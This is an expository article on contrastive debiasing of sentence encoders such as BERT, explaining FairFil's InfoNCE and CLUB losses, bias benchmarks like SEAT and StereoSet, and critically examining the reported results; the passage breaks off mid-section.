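# Contrastive debiasing of text encoders and its cost in representation quality

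## Text encoders, their social biases and how debiasing is measured

Contrastive debiasing trains a text encoder so that its output contains little information about social categories such as gender, race or religion. A text encoder is a pretrained neural network that turns a sentence into vectors, long lists of numbers that other programs can use. The encoder is trained on pairs of sentences that differ only in their category words, such as "The nurse said he was tired" and "The nurse said she was tired", and learns to give both sentences nearly the same vectors. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2021) introduced the approach for sentence encoders. It needs no labels from the tasks the encoder will later be used for, so in principle one round of training covers all of them. The training can also destroy some of what the encoder had learned about language, and later methods add training terms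 to limit the damage.

### From a sentence to a decision

Most experiments on contrastive debiasing use BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT splits a sentence into tokens (words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000), adds a special classification token at the front and computes a vector for each token, called its embedding or representation. Debiasing papers usually use BERT-base, which has 768 entries per vector and 110 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Each token's vector depends on the words on both sides of it, so changing "he" to "she" in "The nurse said he was tired" changes the vector for "nurse". To represent the whole sentence, researchers take the vector of the classification token or an average over all tokens.

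The vectors need a further layer to become useful, which in pretraining is a language-modelling head. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a text, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the encoder and head together to predict the originals, a task known as masked language modelling. If the masked word is "he" in the nurse sentence, the head uses the vector at that position to return a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she". For a practical task such as sorting film reviews, a developer replaces the head with a classifier, in the simplest case a single weight matrix that turns the classification token's vector into one score per label. The developer can then fine-tune, which means adjusting all the encoder's parameters along with the classifier, or freeze the encoder and train only the classifier.

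Text encoders learn social associations from their pretraining text, which for BERT was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. If "she" follows "nurse" in that text more often than "he" does, a network makes fewer errors by giving "she" the higher probability, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction. The resulting association is encoded in the vectors and can affect even "The nurse was tired", where nothing indicates gender. Some gender information is not bias. "The nurse said he was tired" states a gender, and a program needs that information to work out whom "he" refers to.

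Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, found that among the models they tested, those that were better at predicting text also stereotyped more. They thought this might be unavoidable as long as models learn from text that reflects stereotypes. The effect of the choice of training text is less clear. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, found more stereotyping in RoBERTa than in BERT and suspected that the cause was the web pages linked from Reddit that RoBERTa's developers had added to its training data. Nadeem and colleagues guessed that such pages, which GPT-2 also learned from, might have the opposite effect, because Reddit's moderated forums could expose a model to both stereotypes and their opposites. Neither group trained the same model on different corpora, which would settle the question.

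### One task or all tasks

*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) divides debiasing methods into task-specific and task-agnostic ones. Developers apply task-specific methods while training the encoder or its classifier for a particular task. These methods require the task's labels and usually a label for each example's sensitive attribute, such as the gender of the person in a biography. Task-agnostic methods change the encoder beforehand, using general text and typically a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she", so every later task can start from the same altered encoder.

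The methods that preceded contrastive ones are geometric: they look for directions in the space of embeddings that carry the attribute, and delete them. Sent-Debias, from Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, is task-agnostic. Its procedure starts by collecting natural sentences that contain gendered words, from sources as different as Wikipedia, Reddit and transcribed video reviews, and producing a counterfactual swap of each one: the same sentence with "he" turned into "she" and so on. After encoding all the sentences and centring the vectors, the procedure applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most. The top k directions, v₁ to vₖ, make up the "bias subspace". From any new sentence vector h, Sent-Debias then subtracts the part that lies in this subspace:

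ĥ = h − Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

The method depends on the hypothesis that one such subspace works for all sentences, so that the difference between "he" and "she" has the same direction in the nurse sentence as in a sentence about football.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP uses labelled data to learn which directions to remove. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace (the directions that do not affect its predictions), and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than guessing the majority class. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. He and colleagues count INLP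 as task-specific, since Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to encoders already trained for a task. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy adapted it for general use in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) by labelling Wikipedia sentences according to whether they contain male words, female words or neither.

Both methods assume that the attribute is linear, but they differ on how many directions it occupies. Sent-Debias removes a few, while Ravfogel and colleagues report that gender spans dozens to hundreds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single well-chosen projection, which also disturbed the rest of the space less. INLP may therefore need many rounds more because of how it searches than because gender is spread across many directions. The 85.0% is the harder problem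 because linear directions cannot explain it, and it is one reason to try training a nonlinear network instead.

### What a contrastive loss does

A contrastive loss uses an anchor, a positive that should match it and negatives that should not. Suppose the anchor is "The nurse said he was tired". The positive is its counterfactual swap, "The nurse said she was tired", and the negatives are two unrelated sentences from the same training batch, such as "The train leaves at noon" and "Prices rose in March". A function called the critic scores how well the anchor's embedding matches each of the other three. The critic can be cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, or a small network trained to score the match. The loss converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and it is low when the positive's share is close to one.

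If, for example, the positive scores 3 and the negatives score 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. The positive's share of the total is 84%, and the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that share, is 0.17. If the positive scores only 1, its share drops to 42% and the loss rises to 0.86. Training can lower the loss by moving the two nurse sentences closer together or by moving the sentences about the train and the prices further from the anchor, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. InfoNCE, the usual form of contrastive loss, averages this quantity over a batch, with each sentence used in turn as the anchor.

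In task-agnostic debiasing the swap supplies the positive pairs. Task-specific methods form them from labels. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, train a classifier with the combined loss

L = α L_ce + β (L_scl − L_fcl)

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, and α and β are weights. L_scl is a contrastive loss whose positive pairs share a task label, such as "happy". L_fcl is a contrastive loss whose positive pairs share a sensitive attribute. It is subtracted, so training pushes members of the same group apart and lets the groups mix. Shen and colleagues tested the combined loss on sentiment classification of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They deliberately skewed the training data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.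 An ordinary classifier reached 72.1% accuracy, with a gap of 40.2 points between the two groups' true-positive rates (the share of tweets with a given sentiment that the classifier labels correctly). With the combined loss, accuracy was 75.8% and the gap was 13.9 points. The test set had no skew, so a classifier that relied on dialect would have done badly on it, which makes the gain in accuracy less surprising.

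Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, aim at a stricter criterion, equalized odds. It requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among examples with the same true label, so that a toxicity filter, for instance, flags harmless comments equally often whichever group they mention. In terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, the aim is to minimise I(Z; A | Y): what the embedding Z reveals about the attribute A once the task label Y is known. Chi and colleagues show that this quantity is close to

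I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y)

where Z′ is the embedding of a lightly altered copy of the same text. The result holds if the copy and the label together nearly determine Z. One contrastive loss, over examples with the same task label, stands in for lowering the left-hand term; another, over examples that share both label and group, raises the right-hand one. The attribute labels are necessary only in training.

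Task-specific methods can aim directly at fair decisions in the task at hand. A task-agnostic method cannot, because equalized odds is defined in terms of the task label Y, which has not yet been chosen. Its advantage is that users don't have to collect attribute labels or repeat the debiasing for each new task.

### Measuring bias in the vectors: SEAT

A developer who debiases an encoder before knowing its task has to test the encoder itself. The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, by May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, works on the embeddings directly. It takes words from earlier tests of word embeddings and slots them into templates with as little content as possible, such as "This is a nurse". There are four sets of sentences. X and Y name two groups, for instance men and women, and A and B name two sets of attributes, for instance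 careers and family. For one sentence embedding w, the association is the difference between two average cosine similarities:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

The effect size compares the two groups:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over y in Y] / [standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y]

A value of zero means no measured bias. With the sets above, a positive value means that the sentences about men lie closer to the career sentences, relative to the family ones, than the sentences about women do. A permutation test reshuffles the members between X and Y many times to check whether chance could easily produce the difference.

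SEAT effect sizes are hard to compare between papers. On the test that pairs male and female names with career and family, May and colleagues obtained 0.08 for BERT-large. For BERT-base, Liang and colleagues report 0.477 and Meade and colleagues 0.931. A debiased encoder's score is therefore informative only when compared with the original encoder's score in the same set-up. May and colleagues add that SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence, and they doubt that cosine similarity suits newer encoders. A low score also does not by itself show that an encoder will lead to fairer treatment of people.

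### Measuring bias in the predictions: StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare word probabilities, so they require the language-modelling head as well as the encoder. The full StereoSet has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. About half consist of a sentence with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three candidates to fill it: a stereotype ("soft"), an anti-stereotype ("determined") and an unrelated word ("fish"). The rest use a follow-up sentence instead of a gap. Nadeem and colleagues derive three scores from the set.

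The language modelling score, LM, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful candidate a higher probability than the unrelated one; the ideal is 100. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items in which the stereotype gets a higher probability than the anti-stereotype; the ideal is 50. The idealized context association test score, ICAT, combines them:

ICAT = LM × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

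The combination is necessary because a model that knows nothing about language can get a perfect SS. A model that ranks candidates at random puts the stereotype above the anti-stereotype in about 50 of 100 items, so its SS is about 50, which is the ideal score. It also ranks "fish" above a sensible word about half the time, so its LM is about 50 and its ICAT is about 50 × 50 / 50 = 50. Meade and colleagues point out that a debiasing method that merely scrambled the encoder would also move SS towards 50.

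Their measurements give realistic values for comparison. The LM figures for BERT in the table come from the whole StereoSet test set and the SS figures come from its gender items, so the resulting ICAT values only illustrate the formula.

| Model | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Model that always picks the stereotype | any | 100 | 0 |
| Model that picks at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
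| BERT-base | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.9 |
| BERT-base after INLP for gender | 80.63 | 57.25 | 68.9 |

INLP raises ICAT by two points although it makes the model worse at telling meaningful words from unrelated ones. A model with an SS of exactly 50 could even match BERT's ICAT of 66.9 while preferring the unrelated word in a third of comparisons. ICAT alone can therefore hide a substantial loss of language ability, so LM and SS need to be read separately.

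CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, has 1,508 pairs of sentences on nine kinds of bias, 262 of them on gender. For each pair, crowdworkers in the United States wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then changed only the words that identify the group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is again 50. Papers compute this score in two ways. For a pair made up of the nurse sentence and its swap, Nangia and colleagues keep "he" or "she" in place and add up the log-probabilities of the words that both sentences share, so that word frequency alone does not determine the result. Meade and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" themselves. For BERT-base, the two calculations give similar scores on gender (58.0 and 57.3) but very different scores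 on religion (71.4 and 62.9), which has only 105 pairs.

Researchers still rely on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as foundational for the study of stereotypes in large language models. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both datasets but warns that they give only a partial view of stereotyping. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the short, isolated pairs in CrowS-Pairs miss biases that depend on longer context.

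### Measuring what is left of the language: GLUE and SentEval

To measure whether and how much debiasing has worsened an encoder, researchers test it on ordinary language tasks. The benchmark *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) has nine such tasks in English, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same and whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE doesn't require a particular model or training method, but debiasing studies follow Devlin and colleagues in fine-tuning the whole encoder on each task.

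GLUE is therefore a lenient test of the damage done by debiasing. Meade and colleagues found that INLP lowered BERT's average GLUE score only from 77.7 to 76.8, but raised its pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words in held-out text, from 4.5 to 6.2. They conjecture that the GLUE score fell so little because fine-tuning lets the encoder relearn whatever the task requires that debiasing removed.

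SentEval (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) keeps the encoder frozen, takes one vector per sentence, and trains only a logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer on top. Its tasks include classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews, whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and what type of answer a question calls for. Some similarity tasks involve no training and measure how well the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors tracks human ratings. If debiasing has erased a distinction from the vectors, the small classifier cannot restore it. With BERT, however, a low SentEval score may not result from debiasing, because Devlin and colleagues caution that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. SentEval scores are therefore informative about debiasing only when compared with those of the original encoder, with sentence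 vectors extracted in the same way.

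## How FairFil works and what its authors measured

FairFil puts a small network, which Cheng and colleagues call a fair filter, on top of a frozen encoder and trains only the filter. This avoids retraining BERT. Later programs use the filter's output in place of the encoder's. Sent-Debias treats bias as linear in the embedding space, an assumption Cheng and colleagues thought too strong. Because the fair filter is a neural network, it can learn a nonlinear correction.

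### One sentence through the algorithm

The algorithm first searches each training sentence for sensitive words, meaning words on a fixed list. In "The nurse said he was tired", the only listed word is "he". Cheng and colleagues reused Liang and colleagues' lists from Sent-Debias. The gender list has ten pairs: he/she, his/her, himself/herself, father/mother, son/daughter, John/Mary, boy/girl, man/woman, male/female and guy/gal. The religion list has six triples, including synagogue/church/mosque and rabbi/priest/imam.

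Next, the algorithm makes a counterfactual swap. It chooses a different group under the same topic, replaces each sensitive word with its counterpart for that group and leaves every other word unchanged. Gender has only one other group on the list, so the result is "The nurse said she was tired". For religion, the algorithm picks one of several other groups.

The procedure assumes that every sensitive word has a counterpart with an equivalent meaning, but the ten word pairs do not fully meet that assumption. "Her" is paired with "his", so a literal swap turns "I saw her" into "I saw his", and "him" is missing from the list. The list also lacks "wife" and "husband", so "He thanked his wife" becomes "She thanked her wife". Liang and colleagues give "she gave birth to me" as an example of a sentence that should keep its gender. The swap turns it into "he gave birth to me", and training treats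 the two as equivalent.

Cheng and colleagues' second assumption, which they call reasonable, is that the bias in a sentence's embedding comes only from the listed words in the sentence. "The nurse was tired" contains no listed word, so training has no gender-swapped version to compare it with, even if BERT associates nurses with women. The filter may still weaken that association, depending on what the training objective removes.

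The frozen encoder E now turns the original sentence x and its swap x′ into two vectors, z = E(x) and z′ = E(x′). Both go through the same filter f:

d = f(z) = ReLU(Wz + b)

The filter's only learned parameters are the matrix W and the vector b. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The swapped sentence gives d′ = f(z′) in the same way.

The algorithm then computes a loss with two parts:

L = −I_NCE(d; d′) + β · I_CLUB(d; w)

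I_NCE estimates the mutual information between the two filtered embeddings, d and d′. It has a minus sign because training should raise it. The two versions of the nurse sentence share everything except the pronoun, so whatever d and d′ have in common should be content and not gender. I_CLUB estimates the mutual information between d and w, the vector for the sensitive word "he", and training should lower it. The weight β sets how much lowering I_CLUB counts relative to raising I_NCE.

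Finally, gradient descent adjusts the filter and the critic that I_NCE requires, and the algorithm moves on to the next batch. BERT's parameters never change. After training, a developer needs only the encoder and the filter, not the word lists or the critic.

### The InfoNCE term

The mutual information between two variables x and y is

I(x; y) = E[ log ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability of seeing the two together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and E is the average over all pairs. It is zero if x and y are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. Nobody can compute this directly for sentence embeddings, because only samples are available and not the probabilities, so Cheng and colleagues use an estimator:

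I_NCE = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp g(dᵢ, d′ᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp g(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ) ]

N is the number of sentences in the batch, i indexes the original sentences, j indexes the swapped ones, and g is the critic. The numerator contains the score of a sentence with its own swap, and the denominator averages over that sentence's scores with every swap in the batch, including its own.

Suppose a batch has three original sentences, "The nurse said he was tired", "My father took the train" and "The boy paid for the bread", and the critic gives the scores in the table.

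| Original | Score with nurse swap | Score with train swap | Score with bread swap | Ratio for own swap | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ (nurse) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| d₂ (train) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.53 | 0.93 |
| d₃ (bread) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.24 |

For the nurse sentence, the exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, and their average is 3.70. The exponential for the sentence's own swap is 7.39, so the ratio is 7.39 / 3.70 = 2.00 and its logarithm is 0.69. The bread sentence has the lowest ratio because the critic gives the train swap the same score as the correct one. Averaging the three logarithms gives I_NCE = 0.62 nats. If the critic gave every pair the same score, all the ratios would be 1 and the estimate would be zero.

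The estimate I_NCE also cannot exceed log N, because the correct swap's exponential is part of the average, which limits each ratio to N. That limit is 1.10 nats for three sentences and 4.85 for the 128 that Cheng and colleagues used. Telling all of their 183,060 training sentences apart would take 12.1 nats. Once the critic can reliably pick the right swap out of 128 candidates, more detail in the embeddings does not increase the term further.

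*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, explains why I_NCE can be treated as an estimate of mutual information. With the best possible critic, exp g(d, d′) is proportional to how much more probable d′ is next to d than on its own. Substituting this into the loss shows that the mutual information is at least I_NCE, which is log N minus the loss. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that this lower bound falls short of the true value for every finite batch. If the true value is 2 bits, a batch of four can give at most 1.19 bits and a batch of 64 at most 1.93.

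This matters less for training than it might seem, because when Ryu and colleagues built a corrected version that estimates mutual information accurately, it did not produce more useful representations in their experiments. They attribute the success of contrastive learning to the structure that the critic learns rather than the accuracy of the estimate. "Maximising mutual information" is therefore only a loose description of what FairFil's filter does. More precisely, training makes each sentence's swap easy for g to pick out from the rest of the batch. Because g is a learned network, two embeddings can score highly without pointing in the same direction.

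### The CLUB term and the network it depends on

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that raising I_NCE may not be enough. They picture d and d′ as two overlapping circles, where the overlap is the content the two versions share and the crescents on either side hold the remaining gender information. Enlarging the overlap does not by itself empty the crescents, so they add a "debiasing regulariser" to shrink them.

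A lower bound like I_NCE is of no use for this, because pushing down a lower bound leaves the true value free to stay where it is. Minimisation calls for an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, had developed one the year before, and FairFil uses it in this form:

I_CLUB = (1/N) Σᵢ [ log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(wⱼ | dᵢ) ]

Here wᵢ is the vector of a sensitive word from sentence i, taken from BERT's table of token embeddings, where "he" has the same vector in every sentence. The function q is another neural network, which takes a filtered embedding d and returns a probability distribution over word vectors; q(w | d) is its density at w. The first logarithm measures how well q predicts the sentence's own sensitive word, and the second part averages the same quantity over the sensitive words of the whole batch. If d contains no information about the word, q predicts all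 of them equally well and the difference is zero.

A simplified case shows why q has to be trained. Suppose the only sensitive words are "he" and "she", equally common, and an ideal classifier can guess the right one from the filtered embedding 90% of the time. The true mutual information is then 0.37 nats. If q gives the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, the CLUB formula gives 0.88 nats, which is above the true value. If q is poorly trained and assigns only 0.6 to the likelier word, the formula gives 0.16, which is too low. If q doesn't depend on the embedding, the result is zero, although the pronoun is still easy to recover. In this example, the formula gives an upper bound only if q assigns the likelier word a probability of at least about 0.72.

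The theorems in the CLUB paper describe the same situation in general terms. With the true conditional distribution p(w | d) in place of q, Cheng and colleagues prove that the formula is always an upper bound, and that it equals the mutual information only when the two variables are independent. With a learned q the guarantee lapses. The formula is still an upper bound if

KL( p(d, w) ‖ q(d, w) ) ≤ KL( p(d) p(w) ‖ q(d, w) )

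where q(d, w) = q(w | d) p(d), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In words, the joint distribution that q implies must be at least as close to the real one as to a world in which word and embedding are unrelated. If the condition fails, the estimate may be too low, but the error is smaller than ε, provided that q(w | d) is within a divergence of ε from the true p(w | d). In the 0.6 case above, the condition fails: the estimate is 0.21 too low and the divergence is 0.23.

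Fitting q means raising the likelihood it assigns to the observed pairs of embeddings and words, which reduces the divergence on the left of the condition. Every update of the filter changes the embeddings, and therefore p(w | d), so q must be refitted throughout training. For each batch, FairFil's algorithm updates q, computes I_CLUB with the new q, and then updates the filter.

That procedure doesn't check whether the condition holds. Cheng and colleagues model q as a Gaussian and use two small networks to compute its mean and variance from d. A Gaussian has a single peak, but the gender list allows only twenty different word vectors, so q cannot match the true distribution exactly, however long it trains. The CLUB paper's tests offer limited reassurance. In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian data, where the true mutual information is known, CLUB's estimates stayed above the true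 value and had the lowest bias of the methods compared. But q was a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data in those simulations, and the paper's practical tests were on images.

Some later papers that use CLUB omit this caveat. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the estimator to remove unwanted features from reward models, which score language models' answers during training. Its appendix contains an attempted proof that the upper bound holds for any q, but a q that ignores the embedding is a counterexample.

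### How Cheng and colleagues trained the filter

The filter is a single fully connected layer followed by ReLU. If its output has the same 768 entries as its input, it has about 590,000 parameters, roughly half a per cent as many as BERT-base. The critic is a two-layer network with a single output, and the networks for the mean and variance of q also have two layers each. Cheng and colleagues trained with batches of 128 sentences and a learning rate of 0.00001 for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, which comes to about 14,300 updates. They don't list a value for β among their training settings.

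Cheng and colleagues trained FairFil on the 183,060 sentences of the Sent-Debias corpora so that the two methods would be comparable. The corpora include Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, spoken video reviews, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. SST-2, one of the three tasks on which they later tested the filter, is drawn from the same treebank, so it is not entirely independent of the training data, although training did not use the sentiment labels. The method can also be applied to religion and other topics, but the published results are for gender.

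### Bias scores before and after fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues measured bias with six SEAT tests, three using first names to represent men and women and three using gendered terms. Each test compares the two genders' association with career and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts. The scores are absolute effect sizes, so a bias that reverses direction but stays the same size counts as no change.

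FairFil clearly lowers the average effect size on pretrained BERT, from 0.354 to 0.150, compared with 0.256 for Sent-Debias. It lowered the score on all six tests and beat Sent-Debias on four. Without the CLUB term, FairFil's average is 0.179, so most of the reduction comes from the contrastive term and about a seventh from CLUB. Cheng and colleagues also list two older approaches that debias single words and average the results. These score 0.565 and 0.861, both worse than plain BERT.

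People rarely use BERT without fine-tuning it, so Cheng and colleagues ran a second set of tests. They froze the filter they had trained on pretrained BERT, attached it to the encoder and fine-tuned the encoder on one of three tasks: SST-2 (is a film review positive?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) and QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer to a question?). The table gives the effect size for BERT without a filter, then for BERT with FairFil including the CLUB term.

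| SEAT test | Pretrained | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career/family | 0.477 → 0.182 | 0.036 → 0.218 | 0.009 → 0.034 | 0.261 → 0.103 |
| Terms, career/family | 0.108 → 0.076 | 0.010 → 0.377 | 0.199 → 0.119 | 0.155 → 0.206 |
| Terms, maths/arts | 0.253 → 0.124 | 0.219 → 0.263 | 0.268 → 0.092 | 0.584 → 0.323 |
| Names, maths/arts | 0.254 → 0.082 | 1.153 → 0.099 | 0.150 → 0.101 | 0.581 → 0.288 |
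| Terms, science/arts | 0.399 → 0.204 | 0.103 → 0.127 | 0.425 → 0.249 | 0.087 → 0.245 |
| Names, science/arts | 0.636 → 0.235 | 0.222 → 0.005 | 0.032 → 0.127 | 0.521 → 0.167 |
| Average | 0.354 → 0.150 | 0.291 → 0.182 | 0.181 → 0.120 | 0.365 → 0.222 |

FairFil lowers every average effect size, but after fine-tuning it raises the effect size on 8 of the 18 individual tests, including four of the six for SST-2. The drop in the SST-2 average comes from one test, which pairs names with mathematics and the arts. FairFil reduces fine-tuned BERT's effect size on that test from 1.153 to 0.099, while the average of the other five rises from 0.118 to 0.198. Adding the CLUB term also has mixed results after fine-tuning. It lowers the average for each task but raises the effect size on nine of the 18 tests compared with FairFil without it.

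One plausible reason is that the filter no longer matches the encoder after fine-tuning. It was trained to correct the embeddings of pretrained BERT, and it stays fixed while fine-tuning changes those embeddings. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, estimated the bias subspace again each time they fine-tuned the encoder, and they described finding a method that remains effective after fine-tuning as an open problem.

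Noise is another possible explanation. The published tables give single values with no measure of spread. The scores for plain BERT and Sent-Debias also match Liang and colleagues' published absolute values to the third decimal, so Cheng and colleagues apparently copied them. If so, the columns after fine-tuning compare encoders from separate training runs, and part of each difference may be unrelated to the filter. Cheng and colleagues repeated one experiment five times, using subsets of 13,750 Wikipedia sentences as training data. More data generally gave lower and steadier bias scores for both methods, and FairFil did better than Sent-Debias when only a fifth of the sentences were available.

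On pretrained BERT, the three SEAT tests with names improved by 0.29 on average and the three with gendered terms by only 0.12, even though the swap list contains a single pair of names, John and Mary. The filter may have generalised from pronouns and family words to names. But some of the improvement might have appeared without any debiasing, because SEAT depends only on the angles between embeddings, and any new layer changes those. Cheng and colleagues do not report SEAT results for a filter with random, untrained weights, which would test this, or for a filter trained on pairs without a gender swap, which would be a useful second control.

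*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), a more recent paper, also uses a random control. It measures how much gender information each layer of an encoder holds, and it defines a debiasing method as effective only if the amount in every layer falls below both the original model's level and a threshold set by a random baseline.

### Task scores, and what the CoLA figure is

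Cheng and colleagues report the following scores on the three tasks, all under the heading of classification accuracy.

| Task | BERT | Sent-Debias | FairFil without CLUB term | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

FairFil loses about one point on SST-2 and CoLA and half a point on QNLI, in each case less than Sent-Debias does. Adding the CLUB term lowers the score by a further 0.1 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on QNLI, and makes no difference on CoLA. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between fairness and representation quality. The drops are in the expected direction, but differences this small in single runs are weak evidence for a trade-off.

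The CoLA row cannot be accuracy. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) notes that 69% of the sentences in CoLA's validation set are acceptable, so a program that answered "acceptable" every time would be right 69% of the time. An accuracy of 57.6% would make BERT worse than that program. Wang and colleagues score CoLA in GLUE by a different measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

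TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model classifies correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable ones it rejects. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0 however unbalanced the data are.

The 57.6 for BERT is almost certainly a Matthews correlation of 0.576 multiplied by 100. It comes from Liang and colleagues, who called it "performance" and fine-tuned for three epochs. Their code, *sent_debias* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses GLUE's version of the CoLA data. A developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, markuscolab, fine-tuned the same BERT model for the same number of epochs and obtained an accuracy of 82.9% and a Matthews correlation of 0.581 (*bert-base-uncased-finetuned-glue_cola*). FairFil's 56.5 is also below 69, so the same reasoning applies to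 it. Cheng and colleagues seem to have relabelled the row, and they also wrongly describe CoLA as a sentiment task.

The CoLA row shows a drop in correlation from 0.576 to 0.565. This matters because CoLA is the only one of the three tasks that directly tests grammar, where damage from debiasing is most likely to show. Liang and colleagues suggested that removing gender can leave a pronoun mismatched with the rest of its sentence, which would make a grammatical sentence harder to recognise.

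However, all three scores may understate the damage, because fine-tuning can change BERT's output so that the information the task needs passes through the frozen filter. The scores therefore don't measure how much information the filter preserves when BERT is unchanged. They don't measure word prediction either, since none of the tasks uses the language-modelling head. For word prediction, later papers rely on a StereoSet score from a re-implementation of FairFil.

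## What the contrastive objective removes and what it leaves

If a sentence is about a man, its gender-swapped version is about a woman, so the gender of one version predicts the gender of the other. Cheng and colleagues overlook this when they expect the contrastive term to remove gender. They reason that the two versions share everything except gender, so whatever their embeddings have in common should be content.

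### A reversible swap

A training sentence can be written as X = (C, A), where A is the gender of its listed words and C is everything the swap leaves unchanged. The swap produces X′ = (C, A′), where A′ is the other gender. Every word on FairFil's gender list has exactly one counterpart, so a second swap restores the original, even if the first one produced nonsense. Each version therefore determines the other completely, and their mutual information is

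I(X; X′) = H(X) = H(C) + H(A | C)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty about gender (A) that remains once the rest of the sentence (C) is known. No pair of embeddings can share more information than the sentences themselves. An embedding that keeps the whole sentence reaches this maximum, while one that drops only gender reaches H(C). The difference is H(A | C), which is 1 bit if both genders are equally common and the rest of the sentence gives no clue. Taken literally, maximising mutual information therefore favours keeping gender, and an encoder that already preserves the whole sentence needs no filter to reach the maximum.

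The same calculation undermines the picture of two overlapping circles that Cheng and colleagues use to explain their loss. They note that the circles would coincide if the embeddings were perfectly debiased. But the circles also coincide if both embeddings keep gender intact, because each embedding then determines the other. Gender is then part of the overlap, which training enlarges.

Adding more groups weakens the effect but does not remove it. Cheng and colleagues give Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism as an example of a topic with four groups. If the four are equally common and the algorithm picks one of the other three at random, the religion in the swapped sentence has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the religion in the original sentence rules out one option and leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Keeping religion in both embeddings therefore adds log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, to their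 mutual information. For K groups the gain is log₂(K/(K − 1)), which is 0.58 bits for the three religions on FairFil's word list.

The gain would disappear if the algorithm chose among all the groups, including the original one, with equal probability. For gender, this means swapping with probability 1/2. The gender of one version would then provide no information about the other, and maximising mutual information would favour neither keeping nor removing gender.

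### The critic decides whether gender helps

InfoNCE only approximates mutual information, and what it favours in practice depends on the critic. A batch of two sentences, "The boy paid for the bread" and "The girl paid for the bread", shows the difference. Each sentence is the gender-swapped version of the other, so only gender can identify the right match. The scores in the table are illustrative.

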